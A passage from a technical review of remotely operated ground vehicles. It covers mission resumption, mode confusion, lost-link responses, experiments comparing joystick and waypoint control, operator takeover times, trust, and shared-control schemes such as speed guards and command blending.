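| Closest waypoint (A) | 21 m back | Drives into the ditch |

Here, "closest" sends the vehicle straight back into the hazard, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. "Next" is safe only because the vehicle had already passed A. If the operator had taken over at 395 metres, A would still have been the next waypoint, and both options would have sent the vehicle into the ditch. Selecting the waypoint by hand avoids this if the operator looks at the line from the vehicle to the waypoint, not just the waypoint itself.

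ArduPilot's *Mission Rewind on Resume* describes another option, in which the vehicle rejoins its planned track a set distance before the point of interruption. This option is meant for surveys, where a gap in the track means missing data, and is a poor choice for avoiding an obstacle. With a rewind of 5 metres, the cargo vehicle would head for the 398-metre mark, on the wrong side of the ditch, and would have to cross the ditch again to continue.

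### What to check before resuming

The operator should check at least four things before pressing the release button:

- **Position estimate.** Wheel slip on a muddy detour can throw it off, so the operator should check the map icon against a landmark in the video.
- **Map.** The ditch has to be on it. Otherwise the planner may choose a route across the ditch again, whichever waypoint the operator selects.
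- **Goal.** The screen should show the waypoint that the vehicle will head for and the path it will take, before it moves.
- **People nearby.** Someone may be unloading the vehicle, or standing behind it where the camera can't see. A voice call to the people on the spot is more reliable than a narrow camera view.

Some drone software includes a step like this. In FlytBase's *Mission Breakpoint*, the operator selects an interrupted mission and confirms a safety checklist before launching the drone. However, operators may tick any checklist without looking. Drawing the vehicle's next 20 metres of travel over the video would probably help them catch more errors than adding another box to tick.

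The vehicle should also confirm that it has received the resume command, and the operator should get an alert if the command fails or times out. RS JPO recommends both. Without these signals, an operator who sees no movement may press the button again, or walk over to see what is wrong just as the vehicle sets off.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a vehicle is in, or about what it will do in that mode. For example, an operator who believes the cargo vehicle is in manual control will expect it to stay parked, but if its mission is only paused, one press can send it towards the ditch.

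The best-known accident linked to mode confusion is the January 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 into a mountain near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep. Investigators considered a mistake of this kind likely but could not establish it for certain. Airbus later changed the display to show descent rates with four digits so that they no longer resembled angles.

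A milder case involving a ground vehicle appears in *What could be causing ardurover to lose track of next waypoint*, a discussion on ArduPilot's user forum. A user asked why a rover kept abandoning its next waypoint and heading for the first, and suspected poor satellite reception or frequent disarming, which disables the motors. Other users pointed out that disarming resets the mission and confirmed that no setting prevents this. One suggested putting the rover in Hold instead of disarming it when it lost its satellite position. The mode display reads "Auto" before and after the reset, so it does not show that the destination has changed.

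Another forum discussion, *Inability to automatically go to previous waypoint when on last waypoint*, concerns drones. After a drone running ArduPilot finishes its last waypoint, it stays in Auto mode but does not respond to a command to return to an earlier one. PX4, another autopilot, accepts the same command. One participant reported that this confused users because the vehicle was still in Auto. These reports don't measure how often operators make such mistakes, but they show that operators need more information than the name of the mode.

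A better display would show who is driving, where the vehicle will go next, and what will happen if the operator lets go, with messages such as "MANUAL: stops on release" or "PAUSED: will drive to 450 m". RS JPO recommends showing whether joystick driving is active and whether the plan is stopped, executing, paused or failed, but both indicators can be one or two presses away. The driving mode should always be on the screen, since an operator who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to check it.

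Sabanto puts a warning badge on the vehicle's page whenever automatic restart is on. That helps the remote operator but not a person standing beside the tractor. A light on the vehicle showing whether it is parked or is paused and about to move would help both.

### A lost link is an involuntary release

The arbiter cannot distinguish a failed radio link from an operator who has let go of the joystick, so if the link fails, navigation may start driving while the operator is halfway around an undetected ditch. A lock on navigation prevents this if it switches on at every takeover and stays on until an explicit release.

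The operator's equipment helps the vehicle detect a lost link by sending a separate short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is driving. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, a rover can react if it receives no heartbeat from its ground station for 5 seconds by default. The cargo vehicle would travel 10 metres in that time. The autonomy would still be steering in supervised control, but 5 seconds is far too long in manual control, so the vehicle also needs the much shorter timeout on driving commands.

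A heartbeat from the operator tests only one direction of the link. If the video fails while commands still get through, the vehicle receives every heartbeat on time, so the loss of video does not trigger a stop. The operator must then stop the vehicle, or the control unit could do so automatically when no new picture has arrived for, say, half a second.

The right to command the vehicle can also expire. Under the JAUS message standard, the operator's unit has to renew its request for control before a timeout runs out, according to OpenJAUS's *ReportTimeout*. The timeout is set in whole seconds, and a value of zero disables it. In OpenJAUS's state table, an expired timeout has the same effect as a deliberate release. The vehicle tells the last controller that it has released control and then has no controller. If the link is dead, that message won't arrive, so the driver's screen may still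 show the driver in control. If the timeout is disabled, a unit with a flat battery could keep its authority over the vehicle until somebody with a higher authority code took over.

The vehicle also needs a rule for reconnection. Suppose the link fails for 4 seconds and the operator, looking at a frozen picture, keeps the stick pushed forward. The vehicle stops, but when the link returns it receives new joystick commands and sets off at once, perhaps before the operator has seen a new picture. Requiring the operator to release the dead-man switch and press it again would prevent this. ArduPilot similarly requires the operator to select a mode to regain control after a link failure has triggered a mode change.

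### Stopping, continuing, retracing and looking for signal

When the link fails, ArduPilot's rover software can stop the rover, drive it home, retrace its path or do nothing. It can also ignore the loss during a mission in Auto mode. By default, it ignores link failures in Hold mode, so a parked rover doesn't drive home while someone is unloading it.

| Response | In manual control | In supervised control |
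|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually best, because only the operator knew the intended path | Safe in most places, but may strand a vehicle that could have finished its trip |
| Continue the mission | Dangerous if navigation resumes halfway through a detour | Reasonable if the vehicle can detect hazards and its own failures |
| Retrace the path | Possible if the vehicle recorded the operator's driving | Possible, at the cost of delaying or abandoning the trip |
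| Move to regain signal | A short move back along the recorded path may be enough | Works best with a map of radio coverage or other vehicles to relay the signal |

Retracing is appealing because the vehicle has already crossed the ground once. There are two main ways to do it. *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, a US government patent, describes a system that stores the operator's recent commands and replays them in reverse when the link breaks. This needs no satellite positioning, but errors build up if the wheels slip. A heading error of 3 degrees puts the vehicle 1 metre off its old path after 20 metres. *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, another patent, describes a system that stores positions instead. The vehicle drives back from one recorded waypoint to the previous one until it receives a control signal. It can correct for wheel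 slip, but only if its position estimate is good. Both sources are patents, which describe designs but are not evidence of how well they perform.

ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode* also stores up to 500 positions. To save memory, it replaces curves with straight lines and cuts out loops. The operator sets how far the simplified path may stray from the one the vehicle took. If that limit is 2 metres and the operator drove past the end of the ditch at a distance of 1 metre, the simplified path could cross the ditch. The function switches off if its memory fills up, or if the vehicle had a poor position estimate when the operator armed it.

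Moving to regain signal is the least predictable response, because the vehicle may leave its known path. It makes more sense for teams. *When Good Comms Go Bad* analyses recovery behaviours for robots on an urban surveillance mission, starting from the prediction that larger teams would recover more effectively because they offer more nodes to connect to. In *Communication Network Construction Behaviors for Robotic Convoying*, Noren, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used real hardware to test a convoy whose robots individually drop out of formation to act as radio relays. The robots also have a behaviour for re-establishing a broken link. A lone cargo vehicle has no other robots to relay its signal, and is usually better off returning to the last place where it had one.

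### Streets, mines and jammed battlefields

When the link fails in a street, stopping is normally safest. Pedestrians can walk around a stationary vehicle, whereas a vehicle retracing its route may reverse into people or traffic. But stopping is dangerous in some places, such as on a railway crossing. At 2 m/s, the cargo vehicle needs up to 4 seconds to clear a crossing 8 metres wide. The operator could mark such places on the map before the trip, so that in supervised control the vehicle finishes crossing before it stops. In manual control, it could do this only if the onboard software could take over the steering and check that the way ahead was clear.

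Retracing works well in a mine because radio signals fade quickly around corners and behind rock, so the last place with a signal is often a short distance back. Emesent's *Return to Home* describes an underground mapping drone that also follows the path it has already explored, because a direct route home may be blocked. A ground vehicle that retraces its path needs rear-facing sensors, because a miner may have walked into the tunnel behind it. Satellite signals don't reach underground, so the vehicle must find its position by laser or camera. Replaying commands in reverse would be risky over more than a short distance. In a 4-metre-wide tunnel, a vehicle 1.4 metres wide has 1.3 metres to spare on each side, and the 3-degree error above would use up most of that within 20 metres.

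On a jammed battlefield, both stopping and retracing the route can be bad choices. A stationary vehicle is an easy target for drones, and the jamming may last for hours. Returning to the starting point could lead those drones to the operator. Moving to regain signal may achieve little if the jammer covers the whole area. For a vehicle in supervised control, continuing to the delivery point is often the best of these four options, provided it can find its position without satellites. In manual control there is no mission to continue, so the vehicle might drive to a sheltered spot that the operator marked in advance, if it can navigate there with its own sensors.

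According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the Evo Tactical drone continues its mission by default when it loses its link, because its operators expect to lose communication when they fly with its stealth switch on. DeltaQuad also warns that if the failsafe is off and the link drops while the drone is on hold, the pilot can't issue new commands and the drone stays on hold. Unlike a ground vehicle, the drone has to stay airborne while it waits.

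Ukraine's recent self-driven missions suggest that ground vehicles are developing in the same way. The scanned map used for the run of nearly 20 kilometres in principle lets a vehicle navigate without satellites or a radio link. The 17-hour mission that Katola reported in December also suggests that the vehicle did not stop at every break in the signal, although this is an inference from the mission's length.

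Most runs are probably still manual, and a manually driven vehicle that loses its link is often stranded. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* that Ukrainian ground robots made 31,398 runs in October 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many lost their link for good, but even one in fifty would be more than 600 in a month. Someone would have to retrieve or abandon each of those vehicles. In Mukhina's story, two local people who happened to be cycling past stopped and pulled the robot out of the mud with a rope.

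## What experiments show about the two modes and about switching between them

Joystick driving was faster than supervised control on courses full of obstacles, but supervised control with waypoints was faster over a slow link. People who could switch freely between the two did better than with either mode alone, at least in a maze where each mode handled one stretch badly.

### Two Army experiments from 2008

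An early study, *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation* (Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010), compared ordinary joystick driving with three aids. Twelve civilians aged 18 to 25 drove a TALON, a 52 kg tracked bomb-disposal robot, around an outdoor course that they could see only on a screen. The first aid was a camera above and behind the robot, which showed its body and more of its surroundings. The second overlaid the video with the path the robot would take if the stick stayed where it was. The third was waypoint driving, in which the operator picked points in the camera picture and the robot drove to them at a set speed.

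Participants drove the course twice with each arrangement. They followed a painted line through seven bends and then passed 16 obstacles, including gates, a ramp and two slaloms between cones. The table shows the change from ordinary joystick driving, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

| Measure | Raised camera | Projected path | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the painted line | +11% | −35%* | +108%* |
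| Time on the obstacles | −18%* | −11% | +189%* |
| Collisions | −55%* | −44%* | +14% |
| Overall workload | −19% | −15% | +30%* |

With waypoints, people took nearly three times as long to pass the obstacles. Pomranky and colleagues were not surprised, because waypoint driving suits long straight stretches during which the operator searches for something or does another job, and the course did not test that. An operator who has to keep picking new points to weave between cones is in effect steering by hand, but more slowly. The result is a good reason not to use waypoints for the last few metres to a doorway, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform over 600 metres of track.

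The raised camera more than halved the collisions without any autonomy, so the comparison between supervised and manual control depends partly on how good the manual controls are.

In the same year, 13 soldiers tested a larger vehicle, an experimental four-wheeled UGV with a top speed of 16 km/h. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, describes how the soldiers controlled it from inside a moving armoured vehicle over 3.3 kilometres of desert track at Fort Bliss, Texas.

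Each soldier made two runs in each of three modes. In the first, the soldier drove by joystick throughout. In the second, the autonomy drove and the soldier took over with the joystick when necessary. In the third, the soldier intervened by moving a "steerable waypoint", a target 20 to 60 metres ahead of the vehicle, and the autonomy planned the path towards it. The course included cones too low for the vehicle's laser scanner to detect, so the soldiers had to intervene.

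| Average | Joystick only | Autonomy with joystick takeover | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time per obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Standing still at each obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal line at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| Time per reconnaissance detour | 184 s | 226 s | 259 s |
| Standing still on each detour | 3 s | 27 s | 10 s |

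Much of the time lost with joystick takeover came from the handover. On a reconnaissance detour, the soldier had to leave the planned route, read a sign and return. This took about 43 seconds longer with joystick takeover than with the joystick alone, and the vehicle stood still for 24 of those seconds. The vehicle had to stop before the soldier could take over, and the soldiers asked for a way to switch while moving.

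Alban and colleagues calculate that autonomy reduced the driving task by about 45%, because the soldiers held the joystick for only 53% of the run. However, the run took 1,426 seconds, compared with 1,004 for a fully manual run, so the soldiers still held the joystick for about 757 seconds, only a quarter less than when driving manually throughout. They arrived seven minutes later but had both hands free for eleven minutes. The free time justifies the delay for a convoy that has to look out for mines, but not for one under fire.

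The time that autonomy freed did not make the soldiers noticeably better informed. About once a minute, an experimenter asked them a question over their headphones, such as what the vehicle's current heading was, and they answered no more accurately with autonomy than without it. Alban and colleagues suggest that a soldier who was not driving had to search the screen for the answer.

The soldiers rated joystick driving 9 out of 10, the autonomy 7 and the steerable waypoint 4. Some described using the steerable waypoint as "fighting the bot". The same complaint could also apply to ArduPilot's stick mixing, when the operator steers one way and the autopilot another. Familiarity probably influenced these ratings. All 13 soldiers were tank drivers, trained to control their vehicle directly at all times, and they had only half a day to learn the new system.

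The difference in speed is also out of date. In Triest and colleagues' 2026 trials, a full-size vehicle drove itself at 4.3 to 5.2 m/s, compared with an average of about 3.3 m/s for the soldiers using the joystick at Fort Bliss. The ground was different, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but a buyer today shouldn't assume that autonomy is slower. Better autonomy would not remove the stop at each handover, which depends on how engineers design the mode change.

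### Comparisons over a slow link

Supervised control should have a larger advantage when the radio link is poor, because the vehicle makes its own steering corrections. In *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving*, Witus, Ellis and colleagues (2010) tested this idea for military UGVs by varying link quality and ground roughness. Operators either drove manually or marked a goal on the driving video and let the vehicle generate its own speed and turn commands.

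Driving to a point in a picture is harder than driving to a point on a map, because the vehicle must track that point while the camera shakes. Witus and colleagues tried three methods and reported preliminary results. One method, visual dead reckoning, estimates from the pictures how far the vehicle has moved. The other two used visual servoing, which steers by the target's position in the picture.

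Baker and colleagues later got clearer results when they compared their virtual-reality waypoint display with direct control, in which people steered with a thumb pad. Three of the 37 participants felt too sick to finish. The two methods took about the same time without a delay, but people were clearly faster with waypoints when there was a 1-second delay. The delay also lowered usability ratings by about 24 points out of 100 for direct control, but by only 3 to 8 points for waypoints.

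The cargo vehicle's delay of 0.3 seconds lies between these two conditions, so waypoints would probably save it less time. Baker and colleagues also tested waypoints under nearly ideal conditions. Their virtual robot moved on a flat floor among stationary obstacles, with none of the mapping errors a real robot faces. Pomranky and colleagues' slalom was close to the opposite extreme, and most supply routes lie between these extremes.

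### Free switching between the modes

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues tested human-initiated switching, in which only the operator can change the mode. Participants controlled a simulated Pioneer-3DX, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. They had to take it through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back along the only possible route.

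Each participant completed the task in three ways. In manual control, they drove by joystick. In autonomous control, they clicked destinations on a map and the robot drove there, which amounts to supervised control. They could use the joystick in this mode only to free a stuck robot. With free switching, participants could change between the two modes at any time by pressing a button on the joystick.

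The experimenters hindered the robot in one part of the maze and the participant in another. They hindered the robot by adding random errors to its laser scanner's distance readings, which made it harder for the robot to work out its position and avoid walls. They hindered the participant by showing ten cards, each with pictures of two three-dimensional objects, and asking whether the objects were identical but rotated, or mirror images. Each hindrance occurred once on the way out and once on the way back, and the two never overlapped.

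Participants had to give the cards priority over driving, and wrong answers carried a penalty. In pilot tests, the instruction was to do both tasks as well as possible, and people either ignored the cards or guessed.

Twenty-four people took part, and 23 produced usable data. The experimenters varied the order of the modes so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one mode. Everyone first had to complete a training course in all three modes within a time limit and without a collision, with both hindrances present.

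| Average result | Free switching | Manual | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 413.6 s | 429.6 s | 483.9 s |
| Collisions | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 419.2 s | 453.9 s | 490.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

All of these differences between modes were statistically significant, except the difference in collisions between free switching and autonomous control.

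Switching between modes worked best because people could let the robot drive while they studied the cards and take over with the joystick where the scanner was unreliable. In manual control, most collisions happened during the card task, among people who tried to drive and answer at the same time.

Free switching saved 70 seconds (about 15%) compared with autonomous control, but only 16 seconds (about 4%) compared with manual control. Its main advantage over manual control was that people had about a quarter as many collisions.

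Whether manual or autonomous control ranks higher depends on the time penalty for each collision. Chiou and colleagues added 10 seconds per collision, which put manual control ahead. The two would tie at a penalty of about 30 seconds. With a one-minute penalty, autonomous control would take 520 seconds and manual control 575, while free switching would still be fastest at 448. A collision involving a one-tonne vehicle could easily cause a delay of more than a minute, so the cargo vehicle's operator should give more weight to the collision counts than to the small differences in time.

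### Why switching felt harder than autonomy

People rated free switching as more work than autonomous control. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the extra effort came from judging when to switch. Participants called free switching "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it. Most participants were visibly more relaxed in autonomous control.

*Robot Health Indicator* (2023) offers a similar explanation, that operators work harder when they have to watch the robot's data to decide whether to intervene. The researchers designed an on-screen "health bar" to make problems easier to see. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) reports lower workload when the robot chose the mode, but better situation awareness when the operator did.

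Averaging is a simpler explanation that also fits Chiou and colleagues' workload scores. The midpoint between the manual and autonomous scores is 41.5, almost exactly the score for free switching. If people drove manually for about half the run, averaging could produce that score without any extra effort from deciding when to switch. However, people could choose the easier mode at each hindrance, which should have brought the score below the average. Deciding when to switch may therefore have offset some of the effort that switching saved.

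People were also slower at the card task when they had a robot to control. They needed 39 to 42 seconds for a set of cards, compared with about 33 seconds without a robot. The control mode made no significant difference, so having to think about the robot seems to have slowed them even when it drove itself. The cargo vehicle's operator may likewise be slower to spot a drone while supervising the vehicle, even without touching the joystick.

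### How far the maze result carries over

The design of the maze experiment favored switching. Each mode had one bad stretch that the other could handle, and trained participants had a complete map. On the cargo run, a ditch might be invisible to the scanner and also hard to see in the video. The operator then has no obviously better mode to switch to, and the best override is to stop.

The experiment is good evidence that trained people can switch modes effectively when they can tell which mode is performing poorly. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise poor performance on an unfamiliar route. Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Flexible robotic control via co-operation*, reports advantages for switching in various scenarios, so the evidence for a benefit is not limited to this one maze. These results do not establish how large the benefit would be for a loaded vehicle on mud.

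### Why people switch

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Human-initiative variable autonomy*, measured how often operators switched modes, how long they spent in each mode and which they preferred. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) concludes from the team's earlier work that performance alone does not necessarily determine how often people switch or which mode they prefer. Chiou's thesis also stresses operators' personality, trust and understanding of the system.

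Baker and colleagues' participants strongly preferred waypoints. In an optional final round, 22 of them could switch freely between modes and compete for a small prize for speed, and they used waypoints 94.8% of the time. Speed can't fully explain this choice, because the delay applied only to the second half of the round, and earlier trials had shown no significant difference in speed between the modes without a delay.

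People's opinion of a control mode also depends on which mode they used before it. Baker and colleagues' participants gave direct control without a delay a usability rating of about 87 if they tried it first, but only 77 if they had already used waypoints. Losing the robot's help apparently bothered people more than never having had it. A similar effect might make an operator who has supervised 50 smooth trips reluctant to pick up the joystick.

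Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, recorded people's reasons for leaving autonomous control. Twenty people guided a telepresence robot, essentially a video screen on wheels, through a mock-up of a home. Twelve switched from autonomous to manual control, three of them during a simple task and nine during a more complex one. They did so for several reasons:

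- They weren't sure what the robot was doing.
- The robot got stuck or failed to reach its destination.
- They wanted to adjust its final position.
- They had given it the wrong instruction.
- They feared that it would hit something.

Some of these reasons don't involve a failure by the robot. The cargo vehicle's operator might take over to correct for a misplaced waypoint or to line up the cargo bay with a doorway. An engineer who counts every takeover as a failure of the autonomy would therefore underestimate how well it drives.

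Olatunji and colleagues conclude that autonomous control worked better for the simple task and manual control for the complex one. This matches how well participants thought they had done, but not how many completed every part. In the simple task, 17 people completed every part with autonomous control and 19 with manual control. In the complex task, 11 did so with autonomous control and 10 with manual control. These differences are too small to show that either mode worked better, so the study's list of reasons is more useful than its comparison of the modes.

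### Trust after a failure

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability partway through a run affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. People's trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who has taken over with the joystick five times on one trip may therefore end it distrusting the vehicle, even if the vehicle would have avoided every obstacle by itself.

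Researchers had usually measured trust with a questionnaire after the run, which can hide changes during the run. Suppose the cargo operator's trust falls from 8 out of 10 to 3 when the vehicle heads for a ditch, then recovers to 7 by the end of the trip. A final questionnaire would record the 7 but not the drop to 3, when the operator was most likely to take over. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) therefore studied trust as it changed during the run in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*.

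According to a report on a related research project in the grant database Grantome, displaying the robot's status can increase trust but also gives the operator more work. People also trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, possibly because they felt they had no choice but to rely on it. An operator's trust is therefore a poor test of whether the autonomy is reliable, particularly when the video is bad.

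### Measured takeover times

Few researchers have timed takeovers of ground robots. For their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people video simulations of a UGV on a supply run, with a small drone flying about 10 seconds ahead. At a narrow gap beside a truck or between piles of logs, the UGV stopped and prompted the operator to either let it continue by itself or take over. People took 3.57 seconds on average to choose.

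The standard deviation was 3.06 seconds, nearly as large as the average, so some people took much longer. At 2 m/s, the cargo vehicle would travel about 7 metres in the average time and 13 metres in a time one standard deviation longer. The simulated UGV stopped before prompting the operator, so a slow response delayed it but did not let it travel further. Stopping first is a sensible design wherever stopping is safe.

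The result roughly matches the earlier allowance of 3 seconds to notice a problem and get oriented, plus 1 second to react. However, Andersson and Othman's participants received an explicit alert, and some had seen a relevant picture from the drone several seconds before the question. An operator who has to spot a ditch without an alert will probably need longer. People who drove regularly took about 4.6 seconds and the others about 2.5, but the evidence for this difference is weak because the researchers compared several groups.

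Conflicting information made people more likely to intervene. In some trials, the drone's older picture showed the way blocked while the UGV's current view showed it clear. People took over in 31.8% of these trials, compared with 7.6% when the pictures agreed, although the way was clear in both cases. The conflict did not significantly slow their decisions.

These takeovers were unnecessary but understandable, since it was unclear which picture to believe. Several participants did not know how old the drone's picture was, so Andersson and Othman recommend displaying its age. The cargo vehicle's screen could also show the age of aerial photographs and map data.

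Researchers have timed many more takeovers by people seated in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 51 metres in 25.7 seconds, so the average alone is not enough to set a safety margin.

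In the car studies, takeover time depends on factors such as urgency, the type of alert and what else the person is doing, and these probably matter for remote operators too. The measured times transfer less well, because a person in a car has a direct view and a steering wheel within reach, while a remote operator may have been looking at another vehicle's screen. A remote takeover will probably be slower under otherwise similar conditions, though there seems to be no direct comparison.

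### Driving just after a takeover

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that the quality of a takeover depends on mental load and understanding of the situation as well as speed. An operator who takes the joystick within a second but swerves into a tree has done worse than one who takes 4 seconds and steers around it. Car researchers therefore also measure steering, braking and the distance from obstacles after the driver takes control.

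The largest recent studies of remote driving, *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) and *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), cover 25 remote drivers who travelled 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas. A safety driver in each car could override the remote driver by pressing a pedal or turning the steering wheel, so each intervention transferred control from one person to another. The data can help show where remote drivers struggle and how experience affects them, but they don't show how well remote drivers drive in the first seconds after taking over from software.

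The nearest evidence for UGVs comes from the soldiers at Fort Bliss. At the obstacles, their vehicle was on average 1.2 metres from the ideal line, both when they drove throughout and when they could take over from the autonomy. The handovers slowed them down but apparently did not make their steering less accurate. This evidence is indirect because the averages also include obstacles that the autonomy could avoid by itself. The vehicle also stopped before each takeover, which gave the soldiers time to look around. Someone who takes over a moving vehicle might steer less well.

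If stopping helps operators steer accurately, the delay is acceptable on most supply runs. The soldiers' vehicle stood still for about 24 seconds longer per detour than in fully manual driving. At one intervention every 876 metres, the rate with Viswanath and colleagues' best setup, the cargo vehicle would lose about 16 seconds per five-minute trip on average.

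## When the robot can also change the commands or the mode

The soldiers at Fort Bliss chose when to take over, and the vehicle then followed their joystick commands. Other robots give the operator less control. In shared control, software alters the operator's command before it reaches the motors. Some controllers can also switch between manual and supervised control by themselves.

### Software that slows or blocks the joystick

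In safeguarded driving, the operator drives and the software intervenes only to prevent a collision. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes software of this kind on two small robots at the Idaho National Laboratory. The software measures the distance to nearby obstacles by laser and sonar, calculates the highest speed from which the robot could still stop about two inches (5 centimetres) short of them, and caps the joystick command at that speed.

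With steady braking, the cap follows from the braking part of the stopping-distance formula:

highest permitted speed = √(2a(d − m))

Here a is the deceleration, d is the distance to the obstacle and m is the gap to leave. If the cargo vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop half a metre short, the operator can drive at 2 m/s until the obstacle is 1.5 metres away. The cap falls to 1 m/s at 0.75 metres and to zero at half a metre, however hard the operator pushes the joystick. An operator who had to spot the same obstacle on the screen would need 3.6 metres to stop. The guard runs on the vehicle, so it avoids the radio delay and the operator's reaction time.

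Bruemmer and colleagues' guard lowers the speed in many small steps, so the robot stops at the same distance from an obstacle whatever speed the operator commands. This makes the robot easy to predict. When the robot passes beside an obstacle, the guard may slow it but does not stop it.

A guard's decisions depend on what its sensors detect. It would let the operator drive into a ditch that the laser scanner misses, and it might stop the robot from entering tall grass. A guard can also confuse the operator when it is right to stop the robot. As a robot approaches a doorway, the door frame leaves the camera's view well before the robot reaches it. The operator sees the next room and assumes that the robot is through, but the guard has stopped it in front of the frame, and the operator can't tell why from the picture.

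Sometimes the operator knows something that no sensor could detect. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, imagines a crowd standing between a robot and a service lift. The operator hears the signal that the lifts are arriving, knows that the crowd is about to move, and commands the robot to drive straight ahead. The guard ignores this apparently unsafe command, and the robot swerves to the edge of the hallway, where the crowd boxes it in. The operator therefore needs some way to override the guard, though which of them should have final control depends on what the vehicle might hit.

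Bruemmer and colleagues compared guarded joystick driving with a mode in which the robot drove itself and yielded briefly whenever someone moved the stick. Twenty teams of six, mostly school pupils, had to find three mannequins in a maze. They took 641 seconds on average with guarded driving and 467 seconds when the robot drove. The tank drivers at Fort Bliss had been faster with the joystick, but they were experienced drivers and these pupils were new to the robot. The experiment had no unguarded joystick mode, so it does not show how many collisions the guard prevented.

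### Feeling the obstacle through the stick

An operator can easily overlook a warning symbol on the screen, so Bruemmer and colleagues used a force-feedback joystick. Its motors resisted movement in a blocked direction and vibrated the stick if the operator kept pushing. In the doorway, the operator would feel that the robot was blocked in front even though the picture looked clear.

The experimenters also counted the vibrations to measure how often people failed to understand the guard. In a test with 64 visitors to a science museum, those who drove by video triggered an average of 14.3 vibrations in three minutes, while those who drove by a three-dimensional map built from the robot's sensor readings triggered 11.0. Showing people what the guard was reacting to apparently made them less likely to push against it. The map also needed only 64 kilobits per second, compared with 3 megabits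 for the video, which matters on a weak radio link.

Delay makes force feedback less useful. At 2 m/s, the cargo vehicle travels up to 0.6 metres before the operator feels an obstacle and can send a response. The stick may also keep resisting a turn after it has become safe. One remedy is to compute the forces at the operator's end, using a local model of the vehicle's surroundings that is updated with measurements from the vehicle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) describes this approach, called model-mediated teleoperation. The operator then feels resistance at once, but only from obstacles already in the model.

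### Averaging two commands

A stronger form of shared control blends the operator's command with the robot's:

command = (1 − a) × human + a × robot

The weight a runs from 0 (manual control) to 1 (full autonomy). An arbiter can use such a blend for half a second to smooth a takeover, whereas blended driving combines both commands the whole time. Trautman describes this weighted average as the standard method of sharing control, and *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which concerns robot arms, still lists it among the most widely used.

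Blending works well when the two commands differ only in size. For example, when the cargo vehicle's operator steers back to the track at 0.4 radians per second, the radio delay makes the vehicle turn about 7 degrees too far. If the software has half the weight and commands a straight course as soon as the vehicle lines up, the blended turn rate is 0.2 radians per second. The overshoot falls to about 3.4 degrees, which puts the vehicle 0.6 metres off the track after 10 metres. It would be smaller still if the software also steered back.

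It works badly when there are two safe commands with an unsafe one between them. Suppose a rock one metre wide lies in the middle of the track, 4 metres ahead. The operator commands a left turn and the software a right turn, each at 0.4 radians per second. Either turn would move the 1.4-metre-wide vehicle 2 metres sideways by the time it reached the rock, more than the 1.2 metres needed to clear it.

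| Weight of the robot, a | Blended turn rate | Sideways movement at the rock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 left | 2.0 m left | Clears the rock |
| 0.25 | 0.2 left | 0.8 m left | Hits it |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Hits it head-on |
| 0.75 | 0.2 right | 0.8 m right | Hits it |
| 1 | 0.4 right | 2.0 m right | Clears the rock |

Any blending weight between about 0.16 and 0.84 causes a collision if the operator and the planner both keep to their choices. A planner that updates 20 times a second might change its choice once the vehicle had drifted left, but with equal weights the vehicle never drifts. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) sets out the mathematics of how blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one.

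A guard after the blend would prevent the crash, but the vehicle would stop in front of the rock even though the operator's route and the software's route were both passable.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested blending with a robot arm. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help software that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the arm had to put cups on plates and objects in drawers. In the real world, it had to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Without help, the software succeeded in 8.3% of attempts in both settings.

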